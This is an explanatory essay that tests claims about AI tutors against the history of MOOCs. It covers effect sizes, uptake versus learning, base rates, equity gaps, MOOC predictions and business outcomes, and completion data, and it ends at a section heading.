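# What the record of massive open online courses says about claims for AI tutors

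## MOOCs, AI tutors and the terms needed to compare them

A massive open online course, or MOOC, is an online course that anyone can join, usually made up of videos and computer-graded exercises. The best-known MOOCs appeared around 2012, and their promoters predicted that free courses from famous universities would transform higher education and open it to everyone. An AI tutor is software that teaches through dialogue using a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which learns from huge amounts of text to produce its own). AI tutors now attract predictions much like those made for MOOCs, along with the opposite fear that they will widen gaps in how well students learn. Given what became of MOOCs, how credible are these claims?

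MOOCs and AI tutors are hard to compare partly because people who write about educational technology use the same words for different things. "Using" a tool can mean anything from opening it once to working with it for a year, and an "effect" can refer to everyone who was offered the tool or only to those who took it up.

### What a student meets

To take a MOOC, a person creates an account on a platform such as edX, picks a course and registers. Some registrants never come back. The others open the course and find recorded lectures, with problems in between that the platform marks at once. Everybody gets the same lectures and problems, at whatever hour suits them, and usually nobody calls if they stop. A student who scores enough points can earn a certificate. The platform records these steps, so Hansen and Reich (2015), in *Democratizing Education?*, could tell from edX's logs which registrants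 had entered the course material and which of those had earned a certificate.

A session with an AI tutor looks quite different. Khanmigo, which the online-learning organisation Khan Academy launched in 2023, sits in a chat window beside a mathematics exercise. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), a study of Khanmigo in Tennessee middle schools, includes lightly paraphrased exchanges. In one, a student has entered 48 as the area of a triangle. Khanmigo asks how the student got there, and the student types "6 x 8". Khanmigo points out that this gives the area of a rectangle and asks what comes next for a triangle. The student answers "2 rectangles", and Khanmigo keeps asking questions without ever giving the solution. In one of the shorter exchanges, a student types "idk" in reply to a question about the hands of a clock, and after one more question asks for the answer.

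That student could also have used two other kinds of software. Computer-assisted learning, the generation before AI tutors, is practice software with exercises and hints that people wrote in advance. It can mark 48 as wrong and show a stored hint about triangles, but it cannot discuss the mistake, and the hint helps only if an author foresaw that mistake. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) calls this an authoring problem, and it limited tutoring software for forty years. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AutoTutor, an early system that worked well but required its makers to write every feedback rule by hand. A developer can now create a fluent tutor with a single prompt.

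A general chatbot is an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, that hasn't been set up to teach. If a student asks about the triangle, it will usually just solve the problem. The same model can serve as a chatbot or a tutor, depending on how it is set up. For their experiment, Asher and colleagues turned Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, into an AI tutor by giving it the problem, the correct equation and a prepared explanation, and instructing it to withhold the answer and guide the student with questions. Some developers go further and train the model itself on examples of teaching; *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) names LearnLM as one such case. AI tutors also differ in who starts the conversation. During most of the Tennessee trial, Khanmigo started a conversation only after a click, whereas Asher and colleagues' tutor opened a chat after every answer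 a student submitted.

Two claims about AI tutors are worth testing. The first is that they will greatly increase how much most students learn. The second is that they will change the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged students, which optimists expect to narrow and sceptics expect to widen. Both claims need to be more specific before they can be checked. The first needs to specify what students would have done without the tutor, which test will measure their learning, and how large a gain counts as "great". An average gain isn't enough to show that most students benefit, because large gains by a minority can raise the average. Checking the second claim requires results from the same test for richer and poorer students separately, with and without the tutor.

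### From access to learning

A student goes through four steps to benefit from a tool. *Access* means that she can use the tool, *uptake* that she starts using it, *engagement* that she works with it seriously, and *learning* that she can later do more without it. Students drop away at each step, so a figure for one step is a poor guide to the next. Writers have long confused access with uptake. In the early years of the web, DiMaggio and Hargittai objected in *Digital Inequality* that "access" was becoming a synonym for use, although studies that measured both had found that more people had access than used it.

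In the Tennessee trial, students' use of Khanmigo looks very different depending on which step is measured. Among the students whose messages Oreopoulos and Low could match to their exercises, 96% wrote to Khanmigo at least once. But the median student wrote to it on only a third of the days she practised, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which she made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Engagement is also hard to judge from logs. Many messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, and Oreopoulos and Low point out that these could reflect minimal effort or could be just the replies to expect when a tutor asks questions.

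In MOOC records, registering for a course signals interest, and entering the course material counts as uptake. A certificate is good evidence of engagement but weaker evidence of learning, because a student who already knew the subject can earn one.

The last step needs a separate test because success on a task done with help is not the same as learning. *Learning versus performance* (2015), a review of psychological research, distinguishes performance, which a teacher can observe during practice, from learning, which consists of relatively lasting changes in understanding and skill. It finds that performance is often an unreliable guide to learning. In the triangle example, nearly anyone given the hint to halve the rectangle gets 24, but the student may not think of halving next week, with no hint on the screen. If the software did the part of the work she most needed to practise, she may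 be less prepared than a classmate who struggled alone.

An experiment by Bastani and colleagues with high-school mathematics students shows how far practice scores and test scores can diverge. According to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without it, but scored 17% worse on a test of the same topic. Students with a version that gave hints instead of answers solved 127% more practice problems correctly, but did no better on the test than students who had practised on their own.

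Much research on AI tutors evaluates the teaching but not its results. Adak and colleagues coded 88 studies and found that 77 evaluated how well the software taught, such as whether it spotted an error or gave useful guidance. Only 34 measured any later outcome, and that count overstates how many measured learning because it includes task outcomes as well as learner outcomes.

### How large a gain is

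Tests use different scales, so researchers convert gains into standard deviations (SD). A test's standard deviation is the typical spread of students' scores around the average. The size of an effect is the average score of the group with the tool minus the average of the group without it, divided by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 15 points and the group with the tool averages 3 points more, the effect is 3/15, or 0.2 SD.

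Percentiles make the unit easier to picture. The table shows where a student who starts at the 50th percentile, with half of all students below her, would end up after gains of various sizes. It assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that everyone else's scores stay the same.

| Gain | New percentile | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 SD | 54th | Median effect in randomised trials in education |
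| 0.2 SD | 58th | A proposed threshold for a "large" effect |
| 0.3 SD | 62nd | Average effect of human tutoring programmes |
| 1.0 SD | 84th | Just short of the top 1% of effects in trials |
| 2.0 SD | 98th | One-to-one and small-group tutoring in Benjamin Bloom's experiments of 1984 |

The tutoring average comes from the research that Oreopoulos and Low review. The other comparisons come from *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions* (Kraft, 2020), which collected 1,942 effects from 747 randomised trials that used standardised tests. Kraft proposes calling an effect below 0.05 SD small, one from 0.05 to 0.20 medium, and one of 0.20 or more large. An effect of 0.20 SD is substantial relative to normal progress, since by fifth grade American students improve by only about 0.40 SD in a school year. Trials with more than 2,000 students had a median effect of 0.03 SD.

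So "greatly" in the hopeful claim can be defined as at least 0.20 SD on a broad test that students take without the tool. To support a claim that AI tutors equal human ones, the effect would need to be about 0.3 SD. Kraft thinks Bloom's figure of 2.0 SD gave researchers unrealistic expectations. It came from three or four weeks of teaching in probability or map-making, followed by tests on those same topics. Tests matched this closely to the teaching often show effects two to four times as large as broad state tests do.

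The size of an effect also depends on which students' spread is used as the divisor. For the second year of the Tennessee trial, Oreopoulos and Low found a gain of 0.116 SD when they divided by the spread of the comparison students, all of whom had at some point needed remedial mathematics, and 0.084 SD when they divided by the spread of all students in the schools. Both figures describe the same learning. The first is bigger because weak students' scores vary less than those of students in general.

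An average gain can cover all the students offered a tutor or only those who used it. Suppose a district offers an AI tutor to 100 of 200 students, chosen at random. Fifty use it and gain 0.20 SD each; the other fifty ignore it and gain nothing. The average gain across all 100 is 0.10 SD. This is the *effect of assignment*, which researchers call the intent-to-treat effect. Dividing it by the share who took part, one half, gives 0.20 SD, the *effect on participants*. This division is valid only if the offer had no effect on the students who turned it down.

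A school board deciding whether to buy the tutor needs the effect of assignment, because it will be paying for all its students, including those who never log in. The effect on participants is closer to what a student who intends to use the tutor would want to know. Quoting one without saying which can make the same programme look half or twice as good. The definition of taking part also varies. In the second year in Tennessee, the effect of assignment was 0.084 SD and 61% of the assigned students took part, which implies an effect on participants of about 0.14 SD. But students counted as taking part if they were on the list for the remedial sessions, so the 0.14 includes many who hardly wrote to Khanmigo.

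Comparing heavy users with light users gives neither number. Students who choose to practise a lot probably have more motivation and more support at home than the rest, and would have pulled ahead anyway. A platform's largest effects often come from a small, self-selected group of heavy users. Oreopoulos and Low cite the name "5 percent problem" for this pattern.

### Judging a new claim by the record of old ones

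A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gave a 70% chance. Similarly, a person judging claims about AI tutors is well calibrated if they hold each claim with as much confidence as the direct evidence and the record of similar claims warrant. The *base rate* is the share of similar past cases that turned out a certain way, and the *reference class* is the set of cases counted.

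The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, explained why people neglect base rates. A publisher forecasting the sales of a new novel knows about the book itself, such as its author, style and plot, and about how novels usually sell. People rely heavily on the first kind of information, even when it is scanty and unreliable, and Kahneman and Tversky judged this to be perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction. They contrasted an internal approach, which works from the details of the case, with an external one, which treats the case as one of many. These approaches later became known as the inside view and the outside view.

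In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recounts leading a team in the 1970s that was writing a school textbook on decision-making. After a year of good progress, the members each wrote down how long the rest would take, and their answers clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the others had needed seven to ten years. The expert already knew this when writing down an estimate in line with everyone else's. The book took eight more years, and the ministry that had wanted it never used it. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside forecast, the one based on similar teams, a fluke. The case for the method is only that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer should lie.

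The outside view gives a starting estimate, which should then be adjusted for evidence about the particular case. The size of the adjustment should depend on how well such evidence has predicted results in the past. Suppose that educational programmes typically have an effect of 0.10 SD, and that a demonstration of a new tutor leads an observer to expect 0.50 SD. If such impressions deserve a quarter of the weight, the estimate should rise to 0.20 SD, a quarter of the way from 0.10 to 0.50. If they have had no predictive value in the past, the estimate should stay at 0.10 SD, however good the demonstration was.

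Kahneman and Tversky warn that there are usually several candidate reference classes and that choosing between them involves a trade-off. A broad class gives solid statistics, but its cases may have little in common with the one at hand, while a narrow class offers closer but fewer comparisons. An AI tutor belongs to several classes at once. One is educational programmes in general, where Kraft (2023), in *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most*, finds that 36% of the effects in randomised trials fall below 0.05 SD. Another is programmes that expanded after showing promise. Of 67 such programmes that the US Department of Education funded, 12 produced significant gains at scale. A closer class is computer-assisted learning in mathematics, where experiments generally find effects between 0.05 and 0.20 SD. MOOCs, like AI tutors, promise good teaching to anyone with an internet connection,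 but they offer no conversation.

None of these classes rules out an unusually large effect. *How Big Are Effect Sizes in International Education Studies?* again reports a median of 0.10 SD, across 130 trials in low- and middle-income countries, but one effect in ten is 0.38 SD or more, and a future innovation could have a larger effect. The base rate determines how much direct evidence a claim of such a large effect needs. The fear that gaps will widen is also a prediction, so it should be held to the same standard.

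### Gaps between students

Richer and poorer students can differ in whether they have a tool (an *access gap*), how they use it (a *usage gap*) and what they end up learning (an *outcome gap*). The first two go back to the sociologist Paul Attewell, who argued in 2001 that educators saw only the digital divide in access and overlooked a second one in usage. Reich argues in *Justin Reich recommends* that even if everyone received identical technology overnight, children from different backgrounds would therefore still have very different experiences with it.

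Hansen and Reich collect the evidence for that view. In American surveys from 1996 and 2011, students in mostly affluent schools were more likely to use computers for simulations and modelling, while those in low-income schools were more likely to use them for drill and practice. The same pattern appeared with free tools, as teachers in affluent schools set up more wikis (web pages that a class can edit together) and more often used them for joint problem-solving. Making a tool free does little to give students the time, confidence and adult help they need to benefit from it.

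A gap in usage can lead to a gap in outcomes even when a tool teaches everyone equally well. Suppose an AI tutor raises achievement by 0.20 standard deviations (SD) for every student who uses it. If three quarters of richer students and one quarter of poorer students use it, the richer group gains 0.15 SD on average and the poorer group gains 0.05 SD, so the gap between them grows by 0.10 SD.

Hansen and Reich describe two possible effects of a new technology. In "closing gaps", all students benefit and the disadvantaged benefit more. In "rising tide", all students benefit but the advantaged benefit more. Their own MOOC data seemed to fit "rising tide" better. If richer and poorer students, in equal numbers, start 0.8 SD apart, and the poorer group gains 0.3 SD while the richer group gains 0.1, the gap shrinks to 0.6. If the gains are swapped, it grows to 1.0. The average gain is 0.2 SD either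 way, so readers of a trial that reports only an average cannot tell which scenario occurred, and the hopeful claim about learning and the sceptical claim about inequality could both be true. Neither scenario covers the worse possibility that some students end up worse off, as those who practised with ordinary ChatGPT did.

Patterns of use alone do not show whether a technology will widen or narrow gaps in education. Early research on the television programme *Sesame Street* found that socially advantaged children watched it more than other children and learned at least as much from it, which suggested a rising tide. Later research, which Hansen and Reich also cite, found that the programme had narrowed a gap in readiness for school.

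## What was predicted for MOOCs and what happened

In the autumn of 2011, Sebastian Thrun and Peter Norvig opened their Stanford course on artificial intelligence to anyone with an internet connection. About 160,000 people signed up, according to *What Sebastian Thrun Has Learned at Udacity* (Corcoran, 2016). By the following summer, three providers were competing for such students: Udacity, a company co-founded by Thrun; Coursera, a company founded by Daphne Koller and Andrew Ng, also from Stanford; and edX, a non-profit set up by Harvard and MIT and headed by the MIT computer scientist Anant Agarwal. *What public media reveals about MOOCs* (Kovanović, Joksimović and colleagues, 2015) traces the first MOOC to 2008, when Stephen Downes and George Siemens ran a course that had more than 2,300 students but received little press coverage.

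MOOC founders made their predictions in public and put dates on some of them, so anyone can check how they turned out. Public documents can show what people expected and what companies and universities then did, but not whether students learned more from a MOOC than they would have from a textbook.

### The predictions

Thrun's prediction is the best known. *The Stanford Education Experiment Could Change Higher Learning Forever*, a 2012 profile in *Wired*, reports that he expected only ten institutions in the world to be delivering higher education in 50 years, and thought Udacity had a chance of being one of them. The same passage includes his seldom repeated forecast that job applicants would be touting their Udacity degrees within ten years. Both forecasts are the reporter's paraphrases.

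Koller talked more about access than about upheaval. In a June 2012 talk quoted in GOOD's *How Do We Make Online Education More Than Video Lectures?*, she spoke of offering a "top quality education to everyone around the world for free". In a later talk, described in Northeastern University's *Education as a basic human right* (2013), she also said free online education had the potential to help with unemployment, poverty and AIDS. Coursera's business plan also depended on widening access. According to *The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019), the company would turn people who had no access to higher education into online students of the best universities, and would support itself with fees from the fraction who paid for a certificate.

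Agarwal was more willing to name a date. "A year from now, campuses will give credit for people with edX certificates," he told Pappano (2012), whose *New York Times* article, *Massive Open Online Courses Are Multiplying at a Rapid Pace*, declared 2012 "The Year of the MOOC". MIT Technology Review's *The Most Important Education Technology in 200 Years* (2012) reported that edX also hoped to teach a billion students. In that article, Agarwal argued on the basis of cost. The three-person team that used to teach circuit design to 400 students at MIT was now teaching 10,000 online, and he thought it could teach a hundred times more.

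The theory behind the excitement came from Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School. Christensen argued that a "disruptive" technology first wins customers who would otherwise have nothing, then improves until it displaces established firms. He expected online learning to do this to universities. In February 2013, according to ListEdTech, he said that "maybe half" of universities would be in bankruptcy in 15 years. In *Clayton Christensen*, an EDUCAUSE Review interview from the same year, he said he would be very surprised not to see hundreds of bankrupt universities within ten years. He reasoned that an online university could cut its prices by 60% and still make money, while a 10% cut would ruin most traditional ones. Also in 2013, he and his co-author Michael Horn predicted in the *New York Times* that the bottom 25% of every tier of universities would disappear or merge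 in 10 to 15 years. By 2017, Christensen had shortened his timeline for the bankruptcy of half of all colleges to about nine years.

These numbers are only partly about MOOCs. Writing for the Christensen Institute, Horn explains that the forecast started from colleges' rising costs, heavy tuition discounts and a shrinking supply of 18-year-olds, with online learning as an added pressure. Mass closures would therefore be weak evidence that MOOCs had transformed anything.

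Some universities acted on the general alarm. The Economist's *Learning new lessons* (2012) described online provision as "threatening doom for the laggard and mediocre". That summer, the University of Virginia's governing board had already forced out the university's president, Teresa Sullivan, partly because she refused to move faster into online courses. Times Higher Education's *Online university courses for the masses fail to materialise* (2019) recalls that the board reinstated her after protests from staff, students and alumni.

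### The doubts at the time

Most of the later objections to MOOCs were already in print in 2012, some of them in the most enthusiastic articles. Pappano reports that groups of 20 students handed in identical homework, that there were worries about students grading one another, and that few people stayed to the end. In two early courses, more than 70% of the students already had degrees. Ray Schroeder, who directed a centre for online learning at the University of Illinois, told her that instructors could not be available to tens of thousands of people, and that nobody knew how to fit the courses into the system of credit. Other critics disliked the coverage. Downes (2012), in *The Year of the MOOC*, complained that the article left out the people who had invented the form, and EdSurge's *Big Media Fawns Over MOOCs* (2012) reported the writer Audrey Watters's worry that it showed little knowledge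 of the history of educational technology.

A survey taken just as the boom began gives a better idea of how common the doubts were than quotations like these can. In the autumn of 2011, the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked 1,021 internet experts and users to choose between two pictures of higher education in 2020. In the first, it would be "quite different", with mass adoption of distance learning, a move to classes held partly online and partly on campus, and graduation requirements shifted significantly towards customised outcomes. In the second, it would be much the same, with most universities still requiring students to attend lectures in person. Pew's *Bricks and clicks* reports that 60% chose the first and 39% the second.

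The 60% overstates how many people expected a transformation. Many who chose the first picture explained that they were voting for what they hoped would happen, and that they expected something closer to the second. The respondents were also volunteers, recruited by email, at conferences and through social media, so the percentages describe only them. Many of those who expected change dreaded it. Some worried that by 2020 only the rich would be able to afford face-to-face teaching, leaving everyone else with mass courses and automated tests. The current fear that AI tutors will widen gaps between students closely resembles this worry, which respondents expressed before most people had heard of MOOCs.

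Academic leaders at American colleges, who would have had to adopt MOOCs, were cautious from the start. The Babson Survey Research Group asked them about online education each year. The table combines the results reported by Bay View Analytics for 2012, ICDE's *2013 US Survey of Online Learning published* for 2013, and Conversable Economist (2015) for 2014 and for the last column.

| Survey | Offered a MOOC | Planned one | Leaders who did not think MOOCs sustainable |
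|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2.6% | 9.4% | 26.2% |
| 2013 | 5% | 9.3% | 28.5% |
| 2014 | 8% | 5% | 50.8% |

In 2012 more than half of institutions were undecided about MOOCs and another third had no plans to offer one. The share offering a MOOC tripled over the next two years, but the share either offering or planning one barely changed. It was 12% in 2012, 14% in 2013 and 13% in 2014. Colleges that already planned to offer one went ahead, and few others joined them. The last column measures opinion about whether MOOCs could last as a way of offering courses, not whether they taught well.

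### What the newspapers wrote about

Two research teams studied the press coverage, one by counting articles and the other by close reading. Kovanović and colleagues collected 3,958 English-language articles that mentioned MOOCs, from 591 news sources. Only three dated from before 2012. There were 563 from 2012, which the *New York Times* had called the year of the MOOC, and 2,484 from 2013. Coverage was heaviest in the third quarter of 2013 and had fallen by almost half by the second quarter of 2014.

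The team then had a program sort the articles into topics by which words tended to occur together. The four largest topics were four providers: edX, Coursera, the British platform FutureLearn, and Udacity. Financial newspapers were among those that covered MOOCs most, probably because of the investment involved. Only one of the 30 most common topics was outright criticism, mainly that the promised revolution had not arrived. This share probably understates how much criticism readers saw, because a program that sorts by vocabulary can miss doubts scattered through favourable articles such as Pappano's.

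*Making ‘MOOCs’* (Bulfin, Pangrazio and Selwyn, 2014) coded the headlines and short definitions of a MOOC in 457 articles from nine newspapers and education weeklies in the United States, Britain and Australia. The most common theme was a vague sense of inevitable change, with 125 instances. "Free" had 107 and sheer size 102. Teaching methods had 45, and reporters rarely mentioned their limits. Monash University's *Massive Open Online Change?* summarises the team's later paper, also on 457 articles, which found that newspapers portrayed MOOCs mostly in terms of markets, money and mass provision, with little on how students learn.

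### From free courses to paid degrees

Thrun gave up on the original idea before the press did. In November 2013 he told *Fast Company* (reproduced in Longreads, 2013) that while Udacity was on front pages, he was realising that its teaching fell short of what he and others had wanted. "We have a lousy product," he said. Fewer than one in ten students were finishing, and a trial with San Jose State University had gone badly. Udacity would now charge for its classes and concentrate on vocational training. In a comment that Downes quotes, Siemens, one of the two instructors of the 2008 course, wrote that no one had done MOOCs a greater disservice than Thrun, through "wild proclamations".

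The new Udacity was much smaller. Its free courses had attracted 1.6 million students by the time of the interview. In April 2016 Corcoran put the number of people paying for its "nanodegrees" at about 11,000. These short, job-oriented programmes mostly cost $199 a month. MIT Technology Review's *Online Education Pioneer Boots Up a Jobs Program for the Tech Industry* later reported some 3,000 graduates over two years, around 900 of whom had found related jobs. One was an art seller who studied before and after work for five months and became a web developer. Thrun told the magazine that the company was happy to have "moved out of the MOOC space".

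Coursera and edX made a similar change, but took longer. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente date the main steps. Udacity made the first agreement to put a full master's degree online, with Georgia Tech, in 2013. EdX began putting previously free material behind a paywall in 2018, after Coursera and Udacity had done so, and in October of that year became the last of the three to announce professional master's degrees. Typical prices were $21,000 for a master's in accounting from Indiana and $22,000 for an MBA from Illinois. The providers were then competing with contractors that had been running online degrees for universities for two decades. Reich told Times Higher Education that it is hard to sustain a business on teaching alone, because "what people are willing to pay for is the credential".

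One of those contractors, 2U, bought edX in 2021 for $800 million, much of it borrowed. Demand for online study fell after the pandemic, and in July 2024 2U filed for bankruptcy protection. It emerged that autumn as a private company owned by its lenders, with edX still running. The consulting firm Accenture bought Udacity in 2024. Coursera has done best of the three. It went public in 2021, reported revenue of about $695 million for 2024, and in December 2025 agreed to merge with Udemy, a marketplace for practical courses.

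MOOC platforms still found a good deal of lasting use. Harvard Magazine's *Will future online education become limited to professional degrees?* collected replies to Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente from the people they had criticised. Agarwal counted 20 million learners on edX by early 2019, and another 20 million on sites that governments and institutions had built with its free software. At MIT, 99% of undergraduates were using the platform in their ordinary campus courses. The degrees that Coursera and edX support cost between a quarter and a half of what American universities typically charge for online professional degrees. Agarwal also said that 90% of learners in edX's certificate programmes reported a promotion, a raise or a new job as a result. That figure is weaker evidence because it comes from edX's own survey and has no comparison group, and people who take career courses are often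 about to change jobs anyway.

Agarwal's main reply was that seven years is too short a time to judge. His point is reasonable for online education in general, and Bharat Anand, who then ran Harvard's online courses, made a similar one. It is a weaker defense of the claim that free courses would open higher education to everyone, because the providers had by then stopped pursuing that plan. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente concluded that MOOCs would neither transform higher education nor disappear, and would mainly serve people who were already well educated, and the business history since 2019 has borne this out.

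### Scoring the predictions

Few of the predictions are precise enough to mark right or wrong. Agarwal's forecast about credit is among the clearest. In autumn 2012 San Jose State was already using his circuits course, but its own professors led the discussions and set the exams, which is different from accepting a certificate that a student has earned elsewhere. *MOOCs in the Classroom, and for Degrees* (Rosenberg, 2016) reports that by 2016 students admitted to a master's degree could shorten it with work they had done in certain MOOCs. Universities did grant credit, but later than Agarwal expected and for particular programmes.

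Christensen's forecasts are harder to judge because they refer to "bankruptcy". American colleges that file for bankruptcy lose access to federal student aid, so a failing college almost always closes or merges instead. Horn says that he and Christensen were really predicting a failure rate that includes closures and mergers. On that reading, the forecast of "hundreds" within ten years came true. Between 2016–17 and 2017–18, more than 100 for-profit and career colleges closed, along with 20 private non-profit colleges and 20 public ones. But the for-profit sector closed fastest, and it includes the University of Phoenix, one of Christensen's examples of a university that could survive a price war. The EvoLLLution's *The Profit Prophet* also objects that no outcome could contradict the 15-year forecast, because it says only that half of universities "may" be bankrupt.

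The prediction about the bottom quarter has until 2028 to come true, but Horn's own calculation gave only about half as many failures as he and Christensen predicted. The credit-rating agency Moody's had counted about five closures and two or three mergers a year among 2,300 public and non-profit four-year colleges, and in 2015 it expected closures to triple and mergers to double. That would make about 20 failures a year, or 300 over 15 years, which is 13% of the colleges. Horn thought the true rate would be higher, because the number of 18-year-olds would begin to fall steeply in some regions in 2026.

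One prediction in the Pew scenarios came true because of the pandemic, not the cost pressures and new tools that respondents had in mind. Before the pandemic, nearly 20% of American students were in mostly online programmes, and most of the rest still went to campus much as they had in the past. In the spring of 2020, almost every university switched to video calls, which brought about the predicted "mass adoption of teleconferencing and distance learning" within weeks. Graduation requirements stayed largely the same.

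| Prediction | Made | Due | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campuses will give credit for edX certificates (Agarwal) | 2012 | 2013 | True in a weaker form, and late |
| Higher education will be quite different (60% in the Pew survey) | 2011 | 2020 | True in a weaker form |
| Only the rich will be able to afford face-to-face teaching (a worry in the Pew survey) | 2011 | 2020 | False |
| Job applicants will tout Udacity degrees (Thrun) | 2012 | 2022 | True in a weaker form: nanodegrees |
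| Hundreds of universities will be bankrupt (Christensen) | 2013 | 2023 | True in a weaker form: closures |
| Half of US colleges will be bankrupt (Christensen) | 2017 | 2026 | False |
| The bottom quarter of every tier will close or merge (Christensen and Horn) | 2013 | 2023–2028 | Not yet due |
| Half of universities will be bankrupt (Christensen) | 2013 | 2028 | Not yet due |
| Ten institutions will deliver all higher education (Thrun) | 2012 | 2062 | Not yet due |
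| Top-quality education for everyone, free (Koller) | 2012 | No date | True in a weaker form: access, now partly paid |
| EdX will teach a billion students (edX's hope) | 2012 | No date | True in a weaker form: 78 million reached |

The last figure comes from Yidan Prize's *Professor Anant Agarwal*, a profile from when 2U was still publicly traded. The figure counts people "reached", a looser standard than people taught.

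None of the predictions came true as stated. Some came true in a weaker form, usually falling short somewhere between access and learning. Koller and Agarwal were right that huge numbers of people would sign up for free courses from famous universities, but they wrongly assumed that the later steps toward learning would follow.

### The hype cycle

Many people summarise the history of MOOCs as a hype cycle, a term introduced in 1995 by Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the technology research firm Gartner. Gartner draws expectations of a new technology as a curve over time. After a breakthrough, they rise to a "peak of inflated expectations", then fall into a "trough of disillusionment" when results disappoint. Some firms keep working and learn what the technology is good for (the "slope of enlightenment"), and it finally reaches a "plateau of productivity", where its use is ordinary and profitable.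 Each year Gartner publishes charts that place current technologies on the curve and estimate how long each will take to reach the plateau.

MOOCs seem to fit the hype cycle well. Thrun's 2011 course is the trigger, the newspaper coverage of 2013 is the peak, and Thrun's interview and the 2014 Babson survey mark the decline. The paid degrees and career certificates are the plateau.

But the fit depends on choices made after the event about what to measure and what counts as the technology. Press coverage peaked in 2013, but the number of new learners in Harvard's and MIT's courses rose until 2015–16, so in 2014 MOOCs were sliding into the trough by the first measure and still climbing by the second. MOOCs recovered and reached the plateau only if the term includes products that are not open to everyone, such as a $22,000 online MBA. The free courses that caused the excitement never regained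 their peak. Choices like these let people fit the curve to almost anything that became famous and then became less famous.

Reviews of other technologies have found that few follow the curve. The investor Michael Mullany (2016) reviewed Gartner's annual charts of emerging technologies in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles*. Of the more than 200 technologies that had appeared, only a handful followed the curve roughly as expected, and over 50 appeared for just one year. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (Van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) examined expectations about internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and found that the patterns vary a great deal. A 2024 analysis in *The Economist*, *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that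 fall into the trough never recover. If that is about right, a technology's being in the trough is a poor reason to expect it to recover.

The hype cycle is no more useful while expectations are rising, because its curve has no scale. In November 2012, EdSurge was mocking the press for fawning over MOOCs, yet more than four times as many articles appeared the following year. A reader who reasonably decided that November that the peak had come would have been wrong, and so would one who took the growing coverage as a sign of lasting success. The hype cycle offers no way to tell in advance which mistake one is making.

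Selective memory makes the record of predictions look worse than it was. People remember extreme forecasts and sharpen them as they repeat them. Within weeks of the *Wired* profile, The Past Speaks' *Fifty years from now, there will be only ten institutions* (2012) put Thrun's prediction in quotation marks, but in different words from the reporter's. When Siemens repeated it the following year, the 50-year horizon was gone and the prediction had become "in the future there will only be 10 universities", which already sounds refuted. Few people quote the communication professor Steve Jones, who told the Pew survey that "By 2020 not much will have changed", a forecast that held until 2020.

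The predictions in the table were chosen because they are famous, so the share that failed is not a base rate for predictions about educational technology. A base rate requires a set of forecasts collected before the outcome was known. The Pew and Babson surveys come closest for MOOCs, and they show that opinion was much more divided than the headlines. Two in five of Pew's respondents expected little change by 2020, and in 2012 most American colleges were undecided about MOOCs.

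## How many MOOC students finished and who they were

Harvard and MIT logged students' clicks in their edX courses. In the first year, the logs averaged 20 gigabytes per course, according to Harvard Gazette's *Harvard and MIT release working papers on open online learning* (2014). They are the best evidence on how many MOOC students finished, because they include people who would never answer a survey and do not rely on memory. But both universities are unusually famous, so the figures may not hold for other providers.

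### From registration to certificate

Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente analysed every MOOC that Harvard and MIT ran on edX up to May 2018. There were 261 courses, many of which ran more than once, with 12.67 million registrations by 5.63 million people. In the average course run, 52% of registrants never opened the course material. That average weights small and large courses equally, so the share across all registrations is slightly different. For the four years to the summer of 2016, Campus Technology's *Harvard/MIT Report Analyzes 4 Years of MOOC Data* (2017) reports 3.89 million registrants who never entered their course. Harvard VPAL's *Harvard and MIT Researchers Release New Report on Open Online Courses* counts 4.5 million participants who did enter over the same period, so 46% of the total never entered.

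Ho, Chuang and colleagues (2015) found in *HarvardX and MITx* that the share of no-shows rose from 37% to 47% between the first and second years, partly because edX was opening registration longer before courses began. Many people also seemed to register just to keep the option of using the material later, since they might lose access if they didn't register before the deadline.

According to Harvard VPAL, in a typical course from the first four years, about 7,900 people looked at some of the material, 1,500 looked at half or more, and 500 earned a certificate. Earning a certificate typically took 29 hours. Students earned 245,000 certificates across 290 courses.

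The table shows what share of the people who opened a course passed it. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente give figures for everyone, for those who said in a survey that they intended to finish, and for those who paid for a "verified" certificate, which requires an identity check. The last column, for people who did not pay, is calculated from their data. Years run from June to May.

| Year | Everyone | Intended to finish | Paid | Did not pay |
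|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 5.0% | 11.5% | 44.2% | 4.7% |
| 2014–15 | 5.9% | 17.7% | 50.2% | 4.9% |
| 2015–16 | 4.1% | 16.4% | 49.7% | 2.9% |
| 2016–17 | 4.0% | 16.1% | 56.4% | 1.6% |
| 2017–18 | 3.1% | 15.4% | 46.0% | 1.0% |

Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente conclude that completion had not improved in six years, despite many attempts to raise it. Among students who paid nothing, it fell sharply. Paying students accounted for 5% of all passes in 2013–14 and 70% in 2017–18. The main reason is probably that edX stopped giving free certificates. In 2017–18, 21,321 paying students passed and edX issued 20,876 certificates, so people who didn't pay could rarely earn one by finishing. The data also end in May 2018, when some of that year's students may still have been working through their courses.

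### Students who never meant to finish

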